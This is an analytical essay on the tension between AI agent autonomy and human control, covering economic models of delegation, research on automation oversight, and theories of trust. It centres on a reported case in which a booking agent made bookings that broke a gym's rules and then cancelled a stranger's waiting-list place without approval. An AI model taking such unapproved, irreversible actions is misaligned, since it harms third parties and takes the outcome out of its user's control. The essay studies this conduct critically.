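# Autonomy and Control in AI Systems That Are Trusted with Delegated Tasks

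## What is the conflict between autonomy and control in delegated work?

An AI agent is a software system that takes a goal from someone, then chooses and carries out a series of actions towards it, using browsers, email, booking sites and other programs. People delegate errands to agents, and companies delegate parts of jobs. Whoever delegates a task no longer has to do it but is still responsible for the result, and many people want some control over an agent, or some idea of why it acts as it does, before they let it decide things for them. Managers have always had this problem with subordinates. In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu applies the organisational version to software, where the person who delegates gains the other party's expertise but loses some direct control.

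### The gym waiting list

Andrew Bird of Melbourne, who runs an AI document business, ran into a small version of this conflict in April 2026. He was using OpenClaw, a program that lets people assign tasks to an AI agent through WhatsApp, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. He had already used it for his email, calendar and restaurant bookings, and he now asked it to book him into pilates classes that were often full. According to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprinted BBC report, the agent first booked him into classes months ahead, which the gym's rules did not allow. Bird then brought up the waiting list for an upcoming class. The agent cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list and told Bird that he had moved from fourth to third.

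He asked the agent to put the other person back, but it could not, so he had it write up the weakness for the people responsible for the booking system. He wrote on his blog that the bot was helpful rather than malicious.

Accounts differ on what Bird asked for. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him up the list, while Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reports that he asked whether there was a way to move up. The difference matters because an instruction leaves the method open, while a question authorises no action. Bird has deleted the blog post and declined to talk to the BBC, so the wording remains uncertain. In either version, he had not agreed to the method. The Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD (2026), the government's cyber-security agency, described the removal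 as something the user "didn't explicitly approve" and the agent could not reverse.

Delegation means handing over a task together with some authority to decide how to do it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says intelligent delegation also requires a transfer of responsibility and accountability, clear roles and boundaries, clear intent, and a way for the parties to establish trust. In this case Bird, the delegator, handed over the task and the authority but, as far as anyone has reported, set no boundaries.

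An agent's autonomy is the range of decisions it makes without the delegator's instruction or approval. Bird's agent could decide which class to book and when, and Bird discovered that it could also decide whether a stranger kept a place in the queue. Controllability is how far the delegator can direct, correct or stop the agent in time to affect the outcome. Bird could message his agent whenever he liked, but he seems to have learned of the cancellation only when the agent reported that it had gone through, which was too late for a message to help.

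Trust is a willingness to depend on the agent when its failure would do harm. In *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, a survey of the ways agents can influence users' trust, Israelsen and Ahmed (2018) treat trust as a psychological state and distinguish it from the behaviour it leads to, such as assigning a task or switching the agent off. Reliance is the act of depending on an agent, and someone in a hurry may rely on an agent he doubts. Israelsen and Ahmed cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance raised the trust people reported without a corresponding change in their behaviour. A delegator ought to want calibrated trust, which matches how dependable the agent is on the task in hand. Bird, for example, could learn little from a record of restaurant bookings about what the agent would do with a waiting list.

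### Three claims that are hard to hold together

With these terms the conflict comes down to three claims, each of them plausible by itself:

- The independence claim: delegation pays only if the agent decides much of the task alone.
- The trust claim: people trust an agent only if they can control it or understand it.
- The effort claim: controlling and understanding an agent take the effort that delegation was meant to save.

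If all these claims hold, a delegator can get grounds for trusting his agent only by spending the time he hoped to save. This isn't a logical contradiction, because each claim is a matter of degree and a quick enough check would still save some time, but how quick checking can be is an empirical question.

After the gym case, ASD's official advice to individuals was to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to have a human review, approve and monitor what the agent does, particularly where other services or users are involved. But almost anyone would have considered a pilates booking low-risk, and a person who approves each step of a booking saves little effort over making it himself.

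Israelsen and Ahmed discuss the effort claim as a "contradiction of purpose". If people build agents to take over complex reasoning, an agent that exposes and explains its inner workings gives that reasoning back to them. They reply, following Miller, that a delegator is a supervisor, who needs to know whether the agent can do the task within his "intent frame" (his goals, plans, constraints and values) but not exactly how the agent does it. This is a good reply, but it reduces the effort without removing it. To judge whether an agent will stay inside the frame, someone still has to work out what is in it, including the parts nobody thought to state. Bird's frame surely ruled out cancelling a stranger's place, which he says he never meant to happen, but it had probably not crossed his mind to mention it.

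Of the three claims, the trust claim is the weakest as a description of how people behave. The Indian Express reports a study of hundreds of millions of interactions with Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, between July and October 2025. Users delegated document editing, product searches and account settings, and 55% of the agentic queries were for personal use. Probably few of these users understood how the agent worked. Still, they were early adopters, and the researchers observed only reliance, which doesn't show whether people were comfortable or why. The same article also has evidence that supports the claim. Stefano Puntoni, a marketing professor at Wharton, calls control "the other side of the delegation coin", and research cited in a guide he co-wrote suggests that people prefer agents with a moderate amount of autonomy. Too little makes the agent seem less useful,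 and too much makes people feel less free and less in control. The trust claim is stronger as an account of when trust is warranted, though a long record of good results might also warrant trust.

Most proposals for easing the conflict accept the trust claim and try to weaken the other two. Letting the delegator keep a veto, the power to pause, stop or reverse the agent, weakens the effort claim. A veto takes little effort if the delegator seldom uses it, and the agent still decides nearly everything. But it helps only if the delegator notices in time or the action can be undone, and neither was true in Bird's case.

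Agents that defer, by asking when they are unsure and accepting correction, take over the work of spotting doubtful cases. This also weakens the effort claim, and it gives up a little of the independence claim because the agent no longer settles those cases alone. Deference depends on the agent recognizing doubtful cases, so it won't ask about a cancellation that it doesn't consider doubtful.

Limits on an agent's authority can reduce the conflict between autonomy and control. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) notes that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of individual actions, and it proposes a "delegation envelope", a set of actions an agent may take without asking. At the boundary the agent must ask, and beyond it the agent must escalate or do nothing. If it is uncertain whether an action falls inside the envelope, the agent needs a higher probability that it does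 for more severe actions. The delegator then spends most of their effort writing the rules, and the agent has to decide alone only within set limits. In the gym example, a rule against interfering with other people's bookings would have been enough, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand.

The proposal of a shared causal understanding, in which person and agent agree on what causes what and on why the agent acts, relies on the trust claim. It also depends on the effort claim proving wrong, because an understanding built once is meant to serve for many later decisions. Only one approach, relying on experience, rejects the trust claim outright. Puntoni expects reluctance to fade as people build calibrated trust through use, much as sceptics of Waymo's driverless cars can change their minds after a ride.

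### Fixing the steps or fixing the goal

The independence claim requires the agent to decide "much" of the task but doesn't specify how much. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone addressed that question in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998). They argued that the idea of a software agent depends on the idea of acting on someone's behalf, so a theory of agents needs a theory of delegation. They also argued that autonomy should be based on the different kinds and levels of delegation. In what they call closed delegation, the delegator fixes the steps and the agent only executes them, while in open delegation the delegator fixes only the goal and the agent finds the steps. There are degrees in between.

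On this account, how much autonomy a program has depends on what someone has delegated to it. If Bird had fixed the steps (try to book when the class opens, join the waiting list if it is full, then stop), an agent that followed them would not have cancelled anyone's place. But he would have needed to know the steps already, and he could have achieved no more than the gym's own website allowed. Fixing only the goal lets the agent find steps that the delegator didn't know existed. This freedom accounts for most of a capable agent's value, but it also let the agent cancel a stranger's place in the queue.

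In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi pair levels of delegation with levels of help. They argue that anyone who wants to adjust an agent's autonomy as the situation changes must first define these levels. The help given may not match what was delegated, and *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2000) sorts these mismatches by what the helper does with the request. In sub help, the helper does only part of what was requested. In over help, the helper does more than was requested. In critical help, the helper achieves the client's goal but changes the plan. In hyper-critical help, the helper serves one of the client's interests that the client had not considered.

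How the gym case is classified depends on what Bird asked. If he only asked whether there was a way up the list, he wanted an answer and got an action, which is over help. If he told the agent to move him up, he delegated a goal without a plan, so the agent had no plan to depart from, and the mismatch lies in a constraint he took for granted. The classification doesn't quite cover this second version, because Falcone and Castelfranchi set aside conflicts that come from misunderstanding, and an unstated constraint is close to being one.

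### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose a more recent scale that names each level after the role left for the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. To show that the levels don't depend on how good the agent is, they give one agent, with the same model and tools, the same request at every level: help me understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

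| User's role | What the agent does | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on demand; leaves the long-term planning to the user | Runs the whole workflow; the agent acts only on the user's call or approval |
| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user, each with their own tasks | Can edit the plan and the agent's work, and take over at any time |
| Consultant | Plans and acts over long stretches; asks for preferences and expertise | Can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
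| Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or an action that needs sign-off | Approves or rejects; can list beforehand which actions need approval |
| Observer | Makes every decision | Can read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch |

With each level down the table, the user does less and can change less. Feng and colleagues don't recommend one level over the others. They think the approver's role suits work with many low-stakes decisions. When the user only observes, they think the agent's risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases, except where intervention would make the result worse or a closed environment contains the harm.

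Bird doesn't fit neatly into any one row. He could message the agent and ask for changes, as a consultant does, but he was an observer of the cancellation, which he read about afterwards. He needed to be an approver for that step. Feng and colleagues list an obstacle to this among their open questions. An agent may be instructed to seek approval before consequential actions and still be unable to tell reliably which actions are consequential.

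### Capability and autonomy, oversight and control

An agent's capability is what it can do, and its autonomy is what it decides without asking. Feng and colleagues give examples of agents that have much of one and little of the other. A capable agent that must consult its user before each action has little autonomy, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator has considerable autonomy if it runs in the background all day unsupervised.

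The distinction matters because, if autonomy simply grew with capability, every better model would mean less control, and delegators could avoid this only by using worse models. If developers choose the level of autonomy, part of the conflict is a design decision. But only part of it is, because capability affects how much harm an agent can do with a given amount of autonomy. A weaker agent with the same permissions would probably have left Bird in fourth place. The test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy also comes close to measuring capability. Evaluators run the agent alone, then add more and more user involvement, such as approvals and then consultation, until its results pass a set threshold. They assign the level from the least involvement that was enough. This measures how much help the agent needs, rather than how much its developers designed it to seek.

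People also treat oversight and control as the same thing. Oversight means watching, reviewing or approving what the agent does. It is one way to exercise control, but a person can do a lot of it and still control very little. The observer in the table, for example, may read every line of the log but can only switch the agent off. An approver who has stopped paying attention approves everything, which Feng and colleagues call "meaningless rubber stamping". Even an attentive approver may have less control than they appear to. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI support for managers' decisions, uses a distinction from the economists Aghion and Tirole between formal authority, the official right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever has the information and the initiative. A system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while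 managers keep formal authority. Control is also possible without oversight. If the gym's software had blocked customers from cancelling each other's places, the stranger would have kept their place even if nobody was watching the agent.

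## Why does delegation need autonomy, and what does checking cost?

Economists worked out why it is useful to let an agent decide, and how much freedom to allow, long before anyone could delegate a task to software. In their models, the delegator, called the principal, benefits from the agent's knowledge but must accept that the agent has different aims. Economists developed these models for employees, managers and government agencies, so some of the assumptions fit AI agents badly. But the models make the independence claim precise, and adding a cost of checking makes it possible to test the effort claim too.

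### An informed agent with a bias

The standard model of delegation comes from the economist Bengt Holmström. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) describes his 1984 version before changing one of its assumptions. The right decision is a number between 0 and 1. The agent knows the number, while the delegator knows only that every value is equally likely. The delegator's loss is the square of the distance between the agent's decision and the right one, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss. The agent always prefers a decision somewhat higher than the right one, by an amount b called the agent's bias.

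The delegator can't pay the agent to behave differently. He can only choose which decisions to permit, and the agent then picks one. Under these assumptions, he does best to let the agent choose freely up to a ceiling. He sets a lower ceiling for a more biased agent, and if the bias is large enough, he permits only one decision, which amounts to deciding himself.

Judges restrict juries in a similar way, even though juries know the evidence best. Jurors who are unsure about a murder charge may be tempted to compromise on a lesser one, so judges tell them to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence.

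More expertise doesn't always help the delegator. Anesi and Seidmann show that for any intermediate bias, some amateur (an agent who can't tell certain situations apart) serves the delegator better than an expert with the same bias. Presumably this is because an expert can use every distinction she sees to get more of what she wants.

In an AI agent, b can stand for any steady gap between what the agent does and what the delegator would have done with the same information, even if no motive causes it. For example, Andrew Bird's booking agent went further to get him into a pilates class than he would have gone himself.

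### A worked example

The following example is an illustration with made-up numbers. As in Holmström's model, the right action is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the loss is the squared error. The agent sees the right action and overshoots it by b. The delegator has three options:

- He can delegate and accept the result. The agent always misses by b, so he loses b².
- He can decide alone, without the agent's information. His best guess is 0.5, and the squared error then averages 1/12, or about 0.083.
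- He can check. For a cost c in time and effort he finds the right action himself, so he loses only c.

Suppose the agent overshoots by b = 0.1 and checking results in a loss of c = 0.02. The delegator loses 0.01 by delegating, 0.02 by checking and 0.083 by deciding alone. He should therefore delegate without checking, even though he knows the agent will be wrong every time, because correcting the error would lose him twice as much as leaving it. Checking becomes worthwhile only when b² is greater than c, which here means an overshoot of more than about 0.14.

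These numbers illustrate the independence claim. A delegator who checks every action spends 0.02 per task with or without an agent, so the agent saves him nothing. Delegation often saves more than this on real tasks, because checking finished work can be much quicker than doing it.

### Asking for advice, or keeping a veto

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares two choices for a delegator: he can hand over the decision, or he can ask the agent for information and then decide himself. It shows that he does better to hand over the decision, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to his own uncertainty.

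An agent whose advice affects the decision has a reason to slant the advice. In the example, an agent who wants the action to be 0.1 too high will report a number 0.1 too high. A delegator who expects this subtracts 0.1, the agent then adds more, and exact reports become worthless. Only a coarse report can be credible. In the model of "cheap talk" that Crawford and Sobel published in 1982, the most informative report the agent has no reason to falsify is whether the right action lies below or above 0.3. The delegator then picks the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. (An agent who sees exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so she has no reason to prefer either answer.) The delegator's loss averages about 0.031, three times the loss from delegating.

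Foerster and Habermacher describe the choice as one between losing information and losing control. When objectives differ considerably, a decision-maker may prefer to keep authority and accept poor advice.

Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically leaves the delegator worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This counts against using a veto to ease the conflict between autonomy and control, but the finding depends on the model. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, compared the two rules under assumptions he considers reasonable and found that the result does not hold. According to *Informational control and organizational design*, asking the expert can still be better than delegating if the delegator can limit how precise the expert's information is.

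Dessein's argument depends on an agent that adjusts its reports to get its way, which software may not do. If a program overshoots when it acts but reports truthfully when asked, the delegator should ask. If it always overshoots by 0.1, the delegator can easily subtract 0.1 from whatever it proposes, whereas an employee would anticipate the correction and aim higher. So the economic case against vetoes is probably weaker for AI agents than for employees, provided that the agent hasn't been trained to write whatever wins approval.

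### When the delegator doesn't know the agent

So far the delegator has known b exactly, but nobody knows an AI agent that well. Suppose the agent doesn't overshoot at all with probability 0.9, and overshoots by 0.5 with probability 0.1. Its average overshoot is 0.05, half that of the earlier agent. But the average loss from blind delegation is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 per task, two and a half times as much as before, because squaring gives large misses more weight. The loss from checking is still 0.02, so the delegator should now check.

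Now suppose he can find out which agent he has before he decides. Nine times in ten he learns that the agent is accurate, so he delegates and loses nothing. One time in ten he learns that it overshoots, so he checks and loses 0.02. On average he loses 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 a task. Understanding the agent therefore saves him 0.020 − 0.002 = 0.018 a task, not counting whatever he loses by coming to understand it.

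The delegator has to learn how the agent behaves only once, and he benefits with every task. If learning this took as much effort as checking 50 tasks, he would recover that effort after 56 tasks. This assumes that the agent stays the same. If a developer replaces the underlying model, the delegator may have to start over. It also assumes that he has learned how the agent handles the kind of task he delegates. An agent that could recognize when it was likely to overshoot, and asked only then, would spare him some of this work.

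A delegator can recover part of the gain without any understanding by limiting the agent's authority. Armstrong (1995), in *Delegation and Discretion*, studied a delegator who doesn't know whether his agent shares his tastes. A limit keeps an untrustworthy agent from choosing policies the delegator dislikes, but it also restricts a trustworthy one. In the example, the overshooting agent will sometimes choose actions above 1, which are never right. Forbidding only those actions reduces the loss from blind delegation from 0.025 to about 0.017, which is already less than the loss from checking. The best ceiling, about 0.84, reduces the loss to 0.014, although it also stops an accurate agent from taking the highest actions when they are right. For a delegator who can set such a ceiling, understanding is worth 0.012 a task instead of 0.018.

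The expected losses per task are:

| What the delegator does | Agent overshoots by 0.1 | Agent overshoots by 0 (90%) or 0.5 (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Decides alone, uninformed | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Checks every task | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Delegates without checking | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| Delegates under the best ceiling | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| Learns which agent he has, then delegates or checks | nothing to learn | 0.002 |

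The ranking depends on the numbers. If the chance of a bad agent were below 8%, blind delegation would again be better than checking. The conclusion most likely to hold with different numbers is that a delegator who is unsure of his agent must either check the work or risk mistakes on every task.

### Initiative and overload

Holmström's agent already has the information. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, consider an agent who has to go and look for it. The agent and the delegator each investigate a set of possible projects. The delegator learns how good they are with probability E, the agent does so with probability e, and each pays more for a better chance of finding out. If the delegator learns the answer, she picks her favourite project, which is worth B to her. If only the agent does, he recommends his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on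 average, where α (between 0 and 1) measures how well his interests match hers. If she has kept the right to decide, she can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of her own investigation.

The agent's investigation makes a difference only when the delegator hasn't found the answer herself, which happens with probability 1 − E. The more closely she investigates, the less reason he has to do so. Aghion and Tirole base their argument for handing over formal authority on this effect. An agent whom nobody can overrule will show more initiative, but the delegator loses control over which project he picks.

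This part probably doesn't apply to AI agents, which presumably don't search less thoroughly when their user tends to overrule them. But oversight can still limit their search, because an agent that needs approval for every step can explore only as many options as its user has time to approve.

Aghion and Tirole's account of approval fits AI agents better. A delegator who knows little about a project approves what the agent recommends, because anything she picked herself might be worse. For Aghion and Tirole, approving without investigating can be the best an uninformed delegator can do, whereas Feng and colleagues call approval without attention meaningless. The agent then has real authority while she keeps formal authority. This happens more often when decisions are urgent or she is overloaded. If she oversees too many activities and has too little time to learn about each, she "involuntarily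 endorses many suboptimal projects".

One cause of overload is a wide span of control, meaning that one manager supervises many subordinates. Each additional subordinate makes the others harder to monitor. Aghion and Tirole nonetheless argue that, in a sense, the best organizations always operate with overload, so some loss of control is worth accepting.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* treats the right span for AI agents, meaning the number an expert can oversee reliably without too much fatigue or too many errors, as an open research question. The answer will differ between tasks, since critical work needs closer and more expensive oversight than routine work. For high-consequence tasks, the cost of monitoring an AI agent may even make it cheaper to delegate to a human. In the worked example, a check always costs 0.02, but for someone overseeing fifty agents the cost isn't fixed, because each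 check uses time needed for the other forty-nine.

### How well people check

The example also assumes that a check always finds the right action, but decades of research on pilots and plant operators suggest it doesn't. "Ironies of Automation" (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes industrial plants where computers had taken over most of the control. Designers automated the work because they thought human operators were unreliable, then left those operators to watch the machine and step in when it failed. Bainbridge argued that both tasks are hard for people. Even a motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Operators who seldom run the plant by hand also lose the skill to do so, yet they need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has already gone wrong.

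She also saw a difficulty that applies directly to AI agents. If a computer makes decisions because it can weigh more information than a person can, and do so faster, a person can't check in real time that it is deciding correctly. The person can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

Mica Endsley, who studies how pilots and other operators keep track of what is going on, named a related problem the "automation conundrum" in 2017. As automation becomes more extensive and more reliable, the people who oversee it become less likely to notice critical information and less able to take over. If she is right, better agents will need fewer interventions, but people will handle the remaining ones worse.

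Part of the reason is automation complacency, the tendency to stop looking closely at a system that usually works. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do a flight-simulation task by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. The participants missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. They did well when monitoring was their only task, but people usually delegate so that they can do something else.

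Warnings don't reliably help. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a reprinted Financial Times column, describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. It also reports that Amazon has required senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The rule makes clear who will take the blame, but it gives the senior engineers no extra time to read the changes. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. Airlines have had some success in keeping pilots capable by training them in how automation fails and having them occasionally fly by hand, though this also takes time.

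In the worked example, poor checking can be worse than blind delegation. Suppose the delegator faces the uncertain agent and loses 0.02 by checking each task. He finds the right action only some of the time, and otherwise approves whatever the agent did. Checking then beats blind delegation only if it succeeds more than 80% of the time. A delegator who succeeds half the time loses 0.0325 a task in total, which is more than he would lose without checking.

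### Code review at one company

Programmers are among the heaviest users of AI agents, and many software companies already have a system for checking work. A programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to this system at a mid-sized software company after its chief technology officer told engineers, in June 2025, to double their productivity within a year by using AI. He measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company did not limit spending on the tools.

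He and colleagues had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started, then kept rising with use. Their main estimate is that AI had raised a developer's output by about 46% at the level of use in April 2026. The raw increase was larger, from 21.2 pull requests a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

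The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

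These are trends at one company, and a silent approval isn't proof of inattention, since a careful reader may find nothing to say. But the time changes took to merge is consistent with an overloaded system. Among changes that got a commented human review, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, 114 hours at the peak, and around 73 hours in 2026. Overall times fell in 2026, but He and colleagues attribute this to the company routing more changes around careful human review, not to faster reviewing. The company now has to decide how far to trust a second set of agents, the automated reviewers, which researchers have only begun to evaluate.

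He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and after an AI-written change its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. Perhaps the old reviews caught so little that they cost more than the errors they prevented, as in the first version of the worked example. Or perhaps the reviews had prevented problems that take longer to surface, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain, and the company has moved close to blind delegation without knowing its agents' bias. Neither He and colleagues' measures nor a count of merged pull requests would detect slow damage of that kind.

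## Does control build trust or take its place?

A software company may stop reviewing some of its code changes because it has come to trust the tools that wrote them, or because it no longer has enough reviewers. The two cases look the same from outside, and philosophers would distinguish them by the company's attitude. But philosophers disagree on whether someone who keeps checking can trust at all. If trust begins only where control ends, a better off-switch can at most help people manage without trust, whereas if control can support trust, the off-switch may persuade a cautious person to delegate in the first place.

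### Trust as the end of checking

The philosopher Annette Baier called trust "accepted vulnerability" in her 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust". On this view, a delegator who could rule out every failure would have nothing left to trust the agent with. *Contextual Trust* (Kearns, 2022) explains that Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by whether a failure could be a betrayal or only a disappointment. In Baier's example, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and they might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but not betrayed.

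This account fits AI agents badly. Andrew Bird had reason to be dismayed when his agent cancelled a stranger's place in a pilates class, but it is hard to see how a booking program could have betrayed him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that trust can be unwarranted because the conditions it needs don't exist. If goodwill is one of those conditions, trust in software is probably unwarranted, and people can only rely on it.

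Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a form of trust that doesn't need goodwill. Someone who trusts something in this sense stops asking whether it will do its job. A climber stops worrying about her rope, and someone who trusts an online calendar goes to the events it lists. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò apply a similar idea to AI in *In AI We Trust Incrementally* (2020). They argue that, in the simplest case, a person trusts a system if he is willing to rely on it for some goal and doesn't intend to gather more information about whether it can achieve it. By this definition, someone who reads an agent's log every evening relies on the agent but doesn't trust it.

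Computer security takes the same opposition to an extreme. In a "zero trust" network, whose motto is "never trust, always verify", a device gets minimal permissions until it passes strong checks. Kearns points out that nobody could live this way, because verifying even a fraction of what we take for granted would use up all our time. Trust, understood as no longer checking, therefore saves the effort that a delegator wants to save. But these accounts mostly describe the state the delegator would like to reach. A careless person can also stop asking questions, so the delegator still needs to know when it is safe to stop checking.

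### Trust in the agent and trust in the safeguards

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust and control*, accept that control and trust exclude each other, but only when trust means trust in the other party alone. Delegating requires enough trust in the whole arrangement, and safeguards add to that trust. A delegator who doubts an agent's willingness or competence may still be confident enough to delegate if he has a guarantee or a way to step in.

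A delegator who relies on a safeguard has to trust the safeguard itself, or whoever operates it, and has to trust the agent to put up with being monitored. So control moves some of the trust elsewhere, which helps only if the safeguard is easier to judge than the agent. A bank's limit on daily payments is easy to judge, but a second AI system that reviews the first may not be.

Castelfranchi and Falcone also distinguish two functions of control. Influencing control is meant to prevent a violation or mistake, while correcting control is meant to prevent damage after one has happened. Influencing control can raise trust in the narrow sense, since a person who knows that someone may check his work might become more willing or more effective, but in other circumstances it makes him less reliable.

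### A stop button that nobody uses

Suppose the owner of a small shop lets an AI agent pay her suppliers. She can freeze its payments from her phone at any moment, but she has never opened the payment log.

On the first view, she trusts the agent because she relies on it and has stopped asking whether it does its job. She can trust it and still have the button, since having a means of control is different from using it. But the description leaves out why she stopped asking. The agent may have earned her trust, or the button may make her feel safe. In the second case, she stopped asking about the agent only because she takes for granted that the button works.

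*Trust and control* supplies the missing question: what does the button add to her grounds for delegating? If nothing would tell her about a bad payment before the money was gone, it adds nothing, and she is depending on the agent alone. Take the unpredictable agent from the earlier worked example, which makes a large error one time in ten and causes an average loss of 0.025 per task. If she learns of a fraction *n* of these errors in time, and stopping a payment avoids its whole loss, she loses 0.025 × (1 − *n*). When *n* is zero, the button is worthless. But if her bank sent her an alert about just one bad payment in five, her loss would fall to 0.02, the same as if she checked every payment herself. (This ignores false alarms, which would cost her some attention.)

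The second view therefore explains the case better. A human bookkeeper who knew that the owner could open the log might be more careful even if she never did, but an AI agent probably wouldn't be, unless its training has made it behave differently when someone might be watching. For the shop owner, the button is purely a correcting control, and she can use it to correct only the problems she hears about.

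### What trust can rest on

The first view is still right that she has to stop checking at some point, but what justifies stopping is a separate question. The best-known answer for machines comes from *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review of research on trust by the engineers John Lee and Katrina See. They found three bases for trust. Performance is what the system does and how well it has done it so far. Process is how the system works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended.

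The shop example shows why performance isn't always enough. One payment agent might match each invoice against an order, while another pays any invoice that looks genuine. Their records are identical until someone sends a convincing forgery, which the second agent pays. The owner could have foreseen this from the agent's process but not from its record. Purpose matters too. If the agent's developer earns a fee on every payment, the owner might want to know whether that affects how readily the agent pays.

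People do seem to have more than one basis for deciding whether to delegate. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) had 400 online participants decide whether to let a simulated drone choose where to search for targets or give up points to steer it themselves. Some drones could fly in any weather and others failed in rain, and some took more risks than others. The participants then decided whether to delegate mapping and fire-fighting, without seeing how the drone performed at either. Their overall trust in the drone was not enough to predict whether they delegated, because their choices also depended on what they thought it could do and what they thought it was trying to do.

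In *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies*, Danks (2017) argues that autonomy makes trust hard to justify on either of two grounds, prediction or understanding. People usually trust a technology because they can predict it. Danks trusts his computer because he knows what it will do, including when it will break down. He trusts his wife because he knows her beliefs and values, so he understands her actions even when they surprise him. Trust based on prediction corresponds roughly to performance in Lee and See's scheme, and trust based on understanding to process and purpose.

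Autonomy makes systems harder to predict, because people use autonomous systems partly to get good decisions they wouldn't have expected. Danks's example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in one game partly through a move no human player would have made. Current agents are unpredictable even when the task stays the same. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) cites a finding by Bai and colleagues that a coding agent can process up to thirty times as much text in one run as in another on the same task.

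It is also difficult to understand why a machine acts as it does. People understand each other's reasons by assuming that others think roughly as they do, but Danks argues that this assumption fails for machines. A human driver who sees a ball roll into the road slows down in case a child follows. A self-driving car might detect only an obstacle and swerve around it at full speed. Its passengers would have wrongly assumed that it was allowing for a child.

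A delegator needs to predict whether the result will be acceptable, not the steps taken to reach it, so the argument about prediction is weaker than it looks. Nobody predicted AlphaGo's move, but by then it was reasonable to expect AlphaGo to play well. This kind of prediction works best when it is clear what counts as acceptable. The rules of Go define that, but the list of unacceptable side effects for an errand has no obvious end.

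Danks's other argument applies differently to newer technology. Agents built on language models learn from human writing and could probably explain why a ball in the road is a warning. This makes it easier for people to guess at an agent's reasons, but also easier to guess wrong, because the agent sounds like someone who would share their assumptions. Bird's agent could discuss a waiting list fluently, but that didn't guarantee it would treat a stranger's place on it as off limits.

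### Medicines and pilots

The trust claim is that people trust an agent only if they can control it or understand it. This is false as a general claim about trust. Kearns drives to work without fully understanding his carburettor and wears braces without knowing how his dentist reads X-rays. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it reduces inflammation. Airline passengers can't fly the plane or follow what the pilot is doing, and they have no control once the doors close.

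Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, argue that a person who trusts must have a "theory of the mind" of the one he trusts. They object to reducing trust to the probability that the other party will succeed. The objection has some merit, since two bookkeepers who each get 95% of payments right may need very different treatment if one is careless and the other is stealing. But a theory of mind can't be a condition of all trust, because people also trust things without minds, such as climbing ropes. The requirement is more plausible when the trusted party chooses among many possible actions, because the reason for a past failure then helps to predict the next one.

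Passengers and patients rely on evidence that other people collected, such as a track record, instead of their own understanding. If the shop owner's agent has made 300 payments without a mistake, and future payments resemble the past ones, she can be 95% confident that it gets fewer than about one in a hundred wrong. To be equally confident that it gets fewer than one in 10,000 wrong, she would need about 30,000 payments without a mistake. No small shop has that many, but a developer with thousands of customers might be able to provide this evidence if it collects and publishes their results.

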